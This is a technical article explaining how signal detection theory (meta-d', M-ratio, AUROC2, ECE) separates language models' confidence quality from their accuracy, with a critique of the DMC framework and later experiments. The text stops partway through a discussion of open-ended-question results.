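# Measuring how well language models know when they are right, apart from how often they are right

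## How signal detection theory separates confidence from accuracy

Metacognition is the ability to evaluate one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, often by asking participants a question and then having them rate how confident they are in their answer. Researchers now do the same with large language models. If a model's confidence ratings are informative, a user can check the answers with low ratings and rely on the others.

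A model's accuracy is different from how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but accuracy easily distorts any measure of that ability. Psychologists met this problem with human participants decades ago, and their standard solution uses signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence. In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied this solution to language models in their DMC framework ("Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition"). Its score is close to the M-ratio, the dominant measure in psychology.

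### Calibration and sensitivity

The theory distinguishes two tasks. The type 1 task is to answer the question, and type 1 performance is how well the participant does this. The type 2 task is to judge whether that answer is right, usually by giving a confidence rating.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, while metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. For example, a hypothetical model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from its ratings which tenth of the answers is wrong. A hypothetical model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, since all of its answers at 95% are right and none of those at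 60% are. But its metacognitive sensitivity is perfect, because a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every error.

In machine learning the usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, credit it to work by Naeini and colleagues from 2015. The analyst sorts n answers into M bins of equal width by their confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of answers in it. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets the calculation out as a formula. If bin m holds n_m answers, with average accuracy a_m and average confidence f_m, it comes to:

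$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m\,|a_m - f_m|$$

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.9, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins. Four fifths of them have 95% confidence, with a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. The other fifth have 60% confidence, with a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.16.

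AUROC2 measures sensitivity. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every comparison within Model A is a tie, so its AUROC2 is 0.5, which is chance level. Model B scores 1. Only the order of the ratings affects the score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of a participant who assigns 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant has perfect sensitivity but is massively overconfident, because the answers rated 99% are all wrong.

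Model B's fault is easier to fix than Model A's. Relabelling Model B's 95% ratings as 100% and its 60% ratings as 0% would reduce its ECE to zero without changing the model. Model A gives every answer the same rating, so relabelling can't make its ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.09 and Model B 0.074, so B does better on this measure, although A does better on ECE. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives a decomposition from the literature on probability judgments that shows why. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus a credit for resolution, which means placing right and wrong answers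 in distinct confidence categories. The three terms are 0.09, 0 and 0 for Model A, and 0.16, 0.074 and 0.16 for Model B. The first term depends only on accuracy and is largest when a model is right half the time, so accuracy shifts the Brier score whatever the quality of the confidence ratings. AUROC2 has no such term, but accuracy affects it too, though less obviously.

### The equal-variance model

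*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets out in full the standard signal detection model, which shows that route. Suppose a question has two possible answers, S1 and S2, such as whether a sentence from a film review is negative or positive. Each sentence produces some quantity of internal evidence, x, in the observer. The evidence is noisy, so x follows a normal distribution over negative sentences and another, with a higher mean, over positive ones. The model assumes that both distributions have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement.

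The distance between the two means is d', the observer's type 1 sensitivity. If zero is midway between them, the means are −d'/2 and +d'/2. The observer answers S2 whenever x exceeds a criterion, c, and S1 otherwise. A criterion of zero favors neither answer, and a higher one makes the observer less likely to answer S2.

Neither quantity is directly visible, but two observable rates suffice to recover both. The hit rate is the share of S2 items that the observer classifies correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 items that the observer wrongly classifies as S2. If z is the function that turns a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, then

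$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion, c, of about 0. The method is useful because, if its assumptions hold, a change in the observer's bias towards one answer changes c but not d'. The same change in bias can alter the percentage of correct answers.

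Confidence enters through further criteria on the same axis. Evidence far from c is unlikely to have come from the wrong distribution, so an observer who makes full use of the evidence reports high confidence when x falls beyond an outer criterion on either side, and low confidence when it falls between the two. Right and wrong answers then receive high confidence at rates that follow from the areas under the curves. For S2 answers with an outer criterion c₂, and with Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the shares are

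$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{right}) = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2 - d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c - d'/2)}, \qquad P(\text{high}\mid\text{wrong}) = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2 + d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c + d'/2)}$$

These are the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible placement of the outer criteria traces the type 2 ROC curve, and AUROC2 is the area under it.

### Two perfect monitors with different scores

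Two ideal observers differ only in how hard their tasks are. Each has a neutral criterion and reports high confidence when the evidence lies more than 1 unit from it.

The first observer has a d' of 2 and is right 84% of the time. By the formulas, it reports high confidence in 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. The second observer has a d' of 1 and is right 69% of the time. It reports high confidence in 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC2 is 0.73 for the first observer and 0.61 for the second.

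Both observers are defined to use all their evidence when judging confidence, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from type 1 performance. The harder task produces more answers that are close to guesses, and an observer cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. At the limit, an observer with a d' of 0 is right by chance half the time and has no basis for telling its correct answers from its errors. Comparing AUROC2 between a strong language model and a weak one, or between easy and hard questions, therefore mixes differences in how well a model knows when it is right with differences in how often it is right.

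AUROC2 also has a smaller weakness. It can fall when an observer needs stronger evidence to be confident in one answer than in the other, even if the evidence is no worse. Maniscalco and Lau give the example of an observer with the same d' of 2 and the same neutral criterion, who places the outer criteria at −1.5 and 0.76 instead of −1 and 1. Wrong answers get high confidence as often as before, but the share of right answers given high confidence drops from 59% to 54%.

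### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Fleming and Lau quote Thomas Nelson, who wrote in 1984 that "there should not be a built-in relation" between people's accuracy in judging their own knowledge and their performance on the memory test. Nelson favoured gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, report that such correlations shifted with the participant's general level of confidence, and that AUROC2 fixed this but still varied with type 1 performance. Another early attempt, applying the d' formula directly to the type 2 rates, failed because the type 1 criterion cuts off the distributions of evidence for right and wrong answers, as the formulas above show, so neither distribution is normal.

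*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012, *Consciousness and Cognition*) introduced meta-d', the measure now in general use. The ideal-observer model gives the confidence pattern that any d' should produce. Meta-d' comes from the reverse calculation, which starts from the observed confidence pattern and finds the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce it.

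A third hypothetical observer has a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, and so answers 84% of questions correctly. Among both S1 and S2 answers, this observer gives high confidence to 45% of the right ones and 22% of the wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d' and criterion could not produce these rates for either kind of answer, wherever it set its confidence criteria. The rates match those of the ideal observer on the harder task, where d' was 1, so the third observer's meta-d' is 1.

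Real data rarely match any curve exactly, so the analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood. The procedure first estimates d' and c from the answers alone. It then counts how often each confidence level occurs among right and wrong answers, separately for S1 and S2 responses, and finds the meta-d' and confidence criteria that make those counts most probable. It keeps the ratio of criterion to sensitivity fixed at its observed value during the search, so that the ideal observer has the same bias towards one answer as the real one. The confidence criteria for the two responses can vary independently, so the fit does not treat asymmetric criteria as poor sensitivity.

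Since meta-d' and d' share a unit, dividing meta-d' by d' gives a ratio, the M-ratio. It measures metacognitive efficiency, or metacognitive sensitivity relative to what type 1 performance would allow. Both ideal observers in the earlier example have an M-ratio of 1, despite their different AUROC2 scores, and the third observer has an M-ratio of 0.5. On the usual reading, a value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost when the confidence judgment is made. A value above 1 suggests that the confidence rating draws on information that the answer did not, such as evidence that arrived after the decision.

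In their 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a d' of 2. They added random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the evidence used for the confidence rating but not to the evidence used for the answer. Over ten million trials, the fitted meta-d' was 1.07, or roughly half of d'. An M-ratio of 0.5 is evidence that confidence falls short of the signal detection model's ideal, but it does not identify the cause. An observer whose confidence criteria varied from trial to trial would also have a low meta-d', and Maniscalco and Lau accordingly call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory".

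Maniscalco and Lau first tested the measure on people choosing between two visual displays. Metacognitive sensitivity was close to the ideal but significantly below it.

### How well the measure works in people

The M-ratio is meant to be independent of type 1 performance, and two large studies of human data have tested whether it is in practice.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets from two-choice perceptual tasks. Rahnev corrupted a few of the ratings by lowering confidence by a point on right answers and raising it by a point on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as a valid measure should. In one dataset, corrupting 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98.

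The measures differed far more in how much they changed when the task was easier or when confidence ratings were higher overall. The table gives the average of each effect for seven of the 17 measures in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. An ideal measure would show zero in both columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
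|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Gamma, the measure that Nelson preferred, depends on task performance more than any other in the table. Dividing by d' removes nearly all of this dependence but slightly overcorrects, and subtracting d' overcorrects by more. The last two rows come from explicit models of how noise enters a confidence judgment. Meta-uncertainty looks best on both counts together, but it was also by far the least precise of the 17 measures, and a noisy measure will show small effects of any variable. Rahnev concluded that every measure had faults and that none clearly outperformed the M-ratio.

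In the earlier paper *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) judged the M-ratio more harshly, using data from 6,912 participants. To avoid a spurious correlation, Guggenmos estimated d' from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other. The M-ratio still fell slightly as d' rose (regression coefficient −0.08). In simulations with constant noise in the confidence judgment, it also dropped towards zero as type 1 performance approached chance. Too few participants performed that badly to show whether the same happens in people.

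M-ratio is also unreliable when d' is small, because dividing by a small d' turns small errors in d' into large errors in the ratio. Among participants with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, Guggenmos still found negative M-ratios in 2.4% and values above 1.5 in 4%. Rahnev advises using tasks with a d' above 1 (about 69% correct).

Both studies also examined reliability. Guggenmos reported poor "test-retest" reliability, with a correlation between two measurements of the same people of 0.6 or lower for fewer than 400 trials, rising to about 0.85 for 600 to 800. But as Rahnev points out, the two measurements came from alternating trials within a dataset, which makes this split-half reliability. On datasets with a single level of difficulty, or with each level analysed separately, Rahnev obtained split-half correlations above 0.83 for every measure from only 100 trials, and suggests that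 the mixture of conditions in Guggenmos's data explains the lower figures. The M-ratio was much less reliable across days. For 70 people tested on six days, its test-retest reliability was 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.23 with 100, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.84 for d' with 400 trials. This finding rests on one dataset, though a smaller study by other researchers agrees with it. An M-ratio from a single session is thus weak evidence that one person is more insightful than another.

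A shortage of trials is easy to fix with language models. Servajean and Servajean gave each model at least ten thousand items in each task. Mixed difficulty is likely to be a worse problem for models than for human participants in a laboratory. When a test contains both easy and hard items, confidence can follow item difficulty, which inflates the M-ratio even if the observer is no better at monitoring individual decisions. A psychologist can hold the contrast of an image constant, but question sets for language models usually range from trivial to very hard, and researchers cannot adjust their difficulty directly. Mixed difficulty is one reason Rahnev warns against automatically reading values below 1 as lost evidence or values above 1 as extra evidence.

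The type of question also limits when meta-d' can be used. Calculating d' requires two possible answers, each with its own distribution of evidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) drops meta-d' for open-ended questions on the ground that they have no such pair of answers.

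## The DMC framework and its results

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of the M-ratio to language models, so its score is meant to stay the same when only question difficulty changes. Most multiple-choice tests for language models offer four or five options, but d' requires exactly two, so the procedure begins by rewriting the questions.

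### From multiple-choice questions to a score

Wang and colleagues pair the correct option of each question with each wrong option. A question with four options becomes three questions with two options, labelled A and B. Each pair appears again with the options swapped, which makes six questions in all, so A and B are correct equally often. A model may still prefer whichever option comes first, but that preference shows up in the criterion, c.

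The model answers each question and gives a confidence value, usually a number on a continuous scale. The analyst sorts these values into k bins, and the bin number becomes the confidence rating. The analyst then counts how often each rating occurs in each of four groups: right A answers, wrong A answers, right B answers and wrong B answers. The rest of the calculation uses only these counts.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions whose correct answer is A and 1,000 whose correct answer is B, using only two confidence ratings. The counts for its A answers are below, and those for its B answers are identical.

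| | Low confidence | High confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 466 | 375 | 841 |
| Wrong | 125 | 34 | 159 |

The analyst first ignores confidence and calculates d' from the answers alone, with the usual formula. Wang and colleagues call this estimate d̂. The model answers B on 84.1% of the questions where B is correct and on 15.9% of those where A is correct, so d̂ is 2 and c is 0.

The analyst then turns each row of counts into shares. The model gave high confidence to 45% of its right answers and 21% of its wrong ones. The task is to find the ideal observer whose ratings would come closest to these shares. For right B answers, an ideal observer with sensitivity d gives rating i, if it is below the top rating, with probability

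$$P(i \mid \text{right B}) = \frac{\Phi(c_i - d/2) - \Phi(c_{i-1} - d/2)}{1 - \Phi(c_0 - d/2)}$$

Here c₀ is the criterion for choosing between A and B, and the later criteria mark the boundaries between confidence ratings. Similar formulas cover the other three groups. A computer search holds c₀ at the value already found and varies d and the confidence criteria to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed shares. The best-fitting d is called d*.

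In the example, d* is about 1. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 could have given high confidence to the same 375 right answers for each label while giving it to only about 10 wrong ones, but the model gave it to 34. The final score is the ratio

$$\text{DMC score} = \frac{d^*}{\hat d} \approx \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

### Differences from the M-ratio

The quantities in this calculation have established names in psychology, but Wang and colleagues use new ones.

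| Term in the DMC paper | Standard term |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, d̂ | d' |
| Required cognitive ability, d* | meta-d' |
| Metacognitive ability, d*/d̂ | M-ratio |

Servajean and Servajean criticise this choice because it obscures the connection between research on language models and research on people. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), likewise describes the DMC score as "closely analogous to the M-ratio". The DMC score and the M-ratio still differ in their fitting method and in how they treat bias.

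DMC fits meta-d' by least squares instead of the usual maximum likelihood. This is not new either. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) lists least squares among the existing ways to estimate meta-d', and the software available for download from Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* includes a version of it. The choice matters most when errors are rare. DMC turns each row into shares before fitting, so in the example the 159 wrong A answers count for as much as the 841 right ones, whereas maximum likelihood gives every answer equal weight. If a model makes only 20 errors of one kind, changing a single rating moves a share by five percentage points, and least squares gives that change as much weight as an equal change in a share based on hundreds of right answers.

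The other difference is how each method treats a model that favours one answer. The M-ratio fit holds c/d' constant, while DMC holds c itself constant. The same c is a stronger bias when sensitivity is lower. For example, a model with a d̂ of 2 and a c of 0.5 leans towards A and misses 31% of the questions where B is correct. If its d* is 1, DMC compares it with an ideal observer that misses 50% of those questions. Under the M-ratio's rule, c would shrink to 0.25 and the ideal observer would miss 40%. The two rules agree when c is zero or the score is exactly 1. Wang and colleagues publish no values of c, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

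DMC also includes an "optimal metacognition constraint", but it has no effect. It requires accuracy to rise with each step up in the confidence rating, separately for A and B answers. In the equal-variance model, evidence x is e^(dx) times as likely when B is correct as when A is correct. If d is positive, this ratio grows as x increases, so a B answer is more likely to be right the further x lies above the criterion, and an A answer is more likely to be right the further x lies below it. Maniscalco and Lau make the same point. Accuracy therefore rises with confidence whenever the criteria are in the right order, and the standard meta-d' fit already requires that order.

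### Stability across datasets

Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight datasets:

- SAT Math and High School Mathematics
- CommonsenseQA and Global Facts
- Boolean Expressions and Date Understanding
- Professional Medicine
- Business Ethics

The DMC experiments used six methods to elicit a model's confidence. In three of them, the model states its confidence as a number, either directly, after reasoning step by step, or while listing several candidate answers. The other three run the question repeatedly and measure how well the answers agree. One leaves the question unchanged, another alters it, and the last adds misleading hints.

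To test whether DMC separates metacognition from accuracy, Wang and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's scores varied across the eight datasets, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Across the six elicitation methods, the coefficient was between 0.005 and 0.009 for DMC, compared with 0.26 to 0.40 for the Brier score, 0.29 to 0.73 for AUROC2 and 0.45 to 0.70 for ECE. They concluded that DMC had separated the two abilities.

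Stability alone can't establish that, because a formula that returned 0.32 for every dataset would have a coefficient of zero and measure nothing. DMC scores do differ considerably between models and between elicitation methods, but a convincing test would also show that type 1 performance varied across the datasets and that the score did not follow it. The paper reports neither accuracy nor d̂ for any dataset. Another useful check would be to corrupt some of the confidence ratings, as Rahnev did with human data, and see whether the score falls.

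The comparison with AUROC2 has its own problem because the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale places zero. AUROC2 scores of 0.6 and 0.8 have a coefficient of 0.14. Rescaling them so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives 0.2 and 0.6, with a coefficient of 0.5. This may explain part of the gap between the measures. On the ordinary scale, eight AUROC2 scores between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient above about 0.38. Four of the six published values exceed that limit, so either some scores were below chance or a different scale was used.

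The DMC scores, by contrast, vary less than sampling error should allow. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence directly, its eight scores had a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. Even if a model's true score were the same on every dataset, the estimates would differ because each dataset has a limited number of questions. In the worked example, the standard error of the score is about 0.06 with 2,000 independent questions. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment with GPT-5, the M-ratio on one task with 10,000 items had a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.92, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so both figures imply that a standard error of 0.003 would take roughly 900,000 questions per dataset. The exact number depends on the model's accuracy and the number of confidence ratings.

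The real datasets, Global Facts and Business Ethics from the MMLU benchmark, are far smaller, with about 100 test questions each. With four options per question, each set yields about 600 pairs, which would make the standard error in the worked example about 0.12. The true error is probably larger, because the six versions of a question share a correct option and are not independent. Low accuracy would add more noise. In simulations by Guggenmos with 400 to 600 trials, the reliability of the M-ratio was about 0.8 for participants who were right 80% of the time, but only about 0.4 for those right 60% of the time.

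The paper gives scores on all eight datasets for twelve combinations of model and elicitation method, and the spread is narrow in every one. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.008 to 0.012, whether the average is 0.25 or 0.72. These differences are calculated from the published tables, and the calculation does not show why they are so small. Until someone explains the spread or reproduces it, the stability result is weak evidence that DMC separates metacognition from accuracy. DMC's resemblance to the M-ratio is a better reason to expect this separation, since the M-ratio depends only slightly on type 1 performance in people.

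### Differences between models and elicitation methods

Wang and colleagues compared the three models using three of the six elicitation methods. The table gives the average score over the eight datasets.

| Elicitation method | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a number directly | 0.251 | 0.323 | 0.364 |
| Listing candidate answers with confidence | 0.333 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
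| Repeated sampling | 0.380 | 0.599 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.321 | 0.484 | 0.549 |

GPT-4 scored highest and LLaMA2-70B lowest with every method. Wang and colleagues concluded that stronger models also have stronger metacognition. A measure can separate metacognition from accuracy even if models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. But three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and without their accuracies a reader can't tell whether the score still depends partly on type 1 performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models capture language better or imitate human expressions of confidence more closely, but they did not test either explanation. All three models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to those of current models.

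The elicitation method mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-4's score rose from 0.364 with a stated number to 0.723 with repeated sampling. GPT-3.5 with repeated sampling scored well above GPT-4 with a stated number, and LLaMA2-70B with repeated sampling scored slightly above it. A DMC score therefore describes a model together with an elicitation method, and comparing two models is only meaningful if the method is the same. Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity among the limitations of measures based on signal detection theory.

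Wang and colleagues tried the remaining three methods only on GPT-3.5, and the results fit the same pattern. Reasoning step by step before stating a number raised the score only from 0.323 to 0.377. Perturbing the question and adding misleading hints both gave 0.56, a little below simple repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations and hints introduced irrelevant lines of reasoning.

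Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores for stated numbers to overconfidence. But overconfidence alone should not lower the score, because the fit allows for misplaced confidence criteria. It can still lower the score when the analyst sorts the numbers into bins, for example the bins of equal width that they mention. With five such bins, the top one runs from 80% to 100%. A model that gives 95% confidence to right answers and 85% to wrong ones separates them perfectly, but all of its answers would get the same rating. Bins that each hold a similar number of answers would preserve much more of the information. Part of the advantage of repeated sampling could therefore come from a wider spread of confidence values, though the published averages can't show how much.

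### The abstention test

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the DMC score predicts performance on AbstainQA, a task in which a model can decline to answer. They used two measures. Reliable accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer. Abstain accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining. Across nine combinations of a model and an elicitation method (three of each), both measures followed trends similar to that of the DMC score. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that better metacognition could reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

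The evidence is suggestive, but the comparison again mixes metacognition with accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will have a reliable accuracy of about 90% even if it abstains at random. Abstain accuracy has a similar weakness, because a model that always answers scores exactly its ordinary accuracy. GPT-4 could therefore beat LLaMA2-70B on both measures just by being more accurate. Comparing elicitation methods within a single model reduces this problem, but it leaves only three data points per model, and some of the methods can change the answers as well as the confidence. The experiment also didn't test whether improving a model's metacognition reduces its hallucinations. A more direct test would keep a model's answers fixed, vary only the confidence values used to decide when to abstain, and check whether a higher DMC score leads to fewer errors at the same rate of abstention.

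## Later measurements and corrections

Servajean and Servajean published d' alongside the M-ratio, which Wang and colleagues did not do. Their results are therefore the clearest later test of whether such a score is independent of type 1 performance.

### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. In task A, the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative; in task B, whether it came from speech or writing; and in task C, whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each task had two possible answers, so the questions needed no rewriting. The model saw each sentence in a new conversation and gave its answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Tasks B and C used 10,000 sentences per model. Task A used 20,000 because the models rarely got it wrong (a d' of 3.2 means about 95% correct).

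| Model | Task | d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | B | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | C | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | A | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | B | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | C | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | A | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | B | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | C | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1. GPT-5's stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 while its AUROC2 varied between 0.73 and 0.87. DeepSeek showed the same pattern over a wider range of difficulty. Its d' on task C was less than half that on task A and its AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to 0.57, but its M-ratio hardly changed. The rank correlation with d' was 0.9 for AUROC2 and 0.45 for the M-ratio, and the latter is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine results.

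Mistral is the exception, since its M-ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69 as its d' fell. Mistral may monitor itself less well on harder tasks, or the M-ratio may still depend partly on type 1 performance. DeepSeek's d' fell by about as much with no drop in its M-ratio, which is evidence against a dependence that affects every model, but three tasks are too few to decide between the two explanations.

Type 1 performance may not explain all of the changes in AUROC2 either. The models used the full confidence scale only on task A, and on the other tasks Mistral used little more than two of the five ratings. Coarse ratings produce ties, which pull AUROC2 towards 0.5. They affect the meta-d' fit less because it compares the model with an ideal observer using equally coarse ratings.

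The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. DeepSeek on task A has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on task B (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better because its task gave it more evidence, but Mistral made better use of the evidence it had. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and the two cases differ in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed.

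A second experiment tested the theory's claim that bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. Servajean and Servajean added a warning to the prompt saying that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in every task. On task C, its criterion, c, was −0.03 without a warning, −1.43 when the first answer was risky and 0.77 when the second was. The other two models usually shifted in the expected direction too, but by less. Sensitivity, d', showed no clear change in 23 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, as the theory predicts. The largest of the four clear changes was a 41% difference for GPT-5 on task C. Signal detection theory therefore describes these models reasonably well, though a prompt meant to change only their bias can also affect how well they do the task.

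### Models with similar accuracy

For questions with more than two options, another way to control for type 1 performance is to compare models that are about equally accurate. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) did this with small models that choose the next command in the video game Doom. The main test had 600 questions from 42 games, with an average of 7.5 options per question. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of a rule-based program, and confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

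Five models without training on the game were right on 54% to 60% of the questions. Their AUROC2 nevertheless ranged from 0.60 to 0.89.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Accuracy, options shuffled | AUROC2, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
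| Strands Decider 2B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The first two columns are weaker evidence than they appear that equally accurate models can differ greatly in sensitivity, because most of the spread depended on the order of the options. The game lists its options in a fixed order, and the first one was correct in 41% of the questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, four of the five models had sensitivities between 0.68 and 0.72. The fifth, Strands Decider, stayed near chance, but its accuracy dropped to 38%, so it was no longer comparable to the others.

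A model can also get a high AUROC2 through crude self-monitoring. The base version of Laya was right on 98% of the questions where the correct command was to fight and on none where it was to leave the level. Its confidence was high for fights and low for exits, which was enough for an AUROC2 of 0.89. When Bailo compared right and wrong answers only within the same category of correct command, the figure fell to 0.52, or about chance. By contrast, Strands Decider and Kev 9B scored 0.77 and 0.74 within categories. This is another case of the mixed-difficulty problem, which matching models on overall accuracy does not remove.

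Even crude monitoring can be useful. Bailo passed each model's least confident 30% of answers to a larger reasoning model and compared the result with passing on a random 30%. Unlike the AbstainQA experiment, this comparison keeps the small model's answers fixed. Choosing by confidence beat random choice by 15 percentage points for the base version of Laya, but gained nothing for Strands Decider or Kev 9B. Across nine models, each tested with both option orders, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with AUROC2. The size of the gain is less certain, because it was 13 points when Bailo used separate games to choose the model and the share of answers to pass on, and 8 when the options were also shuffled.

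### Why meta-d' fails on open-ended questions

Many tests of language models don't give answer options. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried to extend the M-ratio to such questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which has gone through three versions with different conclusions. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered the same 8,000 factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. They did so at seven settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

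Version 1 reported M-ratios from 0.85 to 1.05 on TriviaQA. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can apply meta-d' to open-ended questions by relabelling the answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but that some of its assumptions may then fail. Version 1 used this relabelling, which caused a more serious problem than a loss of precision.

In a two-choice task, d' comes from the answers alone. An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" has no S1 and S2, so the only data are confidence and correctness. To calculate d', version 1 treated wrong answers as S1 items and right answers as S2 items. It sorted confidence into eight bins and treated the upper four as a "response" of S2. d' then measures how much more often right answers fall in the upper half than wrong ones do, and meta-d' measures how right and wrong answers are spread within each half.

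Both numbers in the M-ratio then measure the distance between the same two distributions of confidence. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, the two numbers are equal, whatever the distance. Suppose one model's average confidence is 2 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and another's is only 0.2 higher. Both models have an M-ratio of 1, although the first model's confidence is highly informative and the second's is almost useless. Departures from 1 reflect sampling error or the shape of the distributions, not efficiency.

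Version 1's own results show the problem. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the probability that a random value from the one with the higher mean exceeds a random value from the other is Φ(d'/√2). The fourth column below gives this probability for each model.

| Model | Accuracy | "d'" | AUROC2 implied by "d'" | Reported AUROC2 | "M-ratio" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
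| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.43 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.54 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

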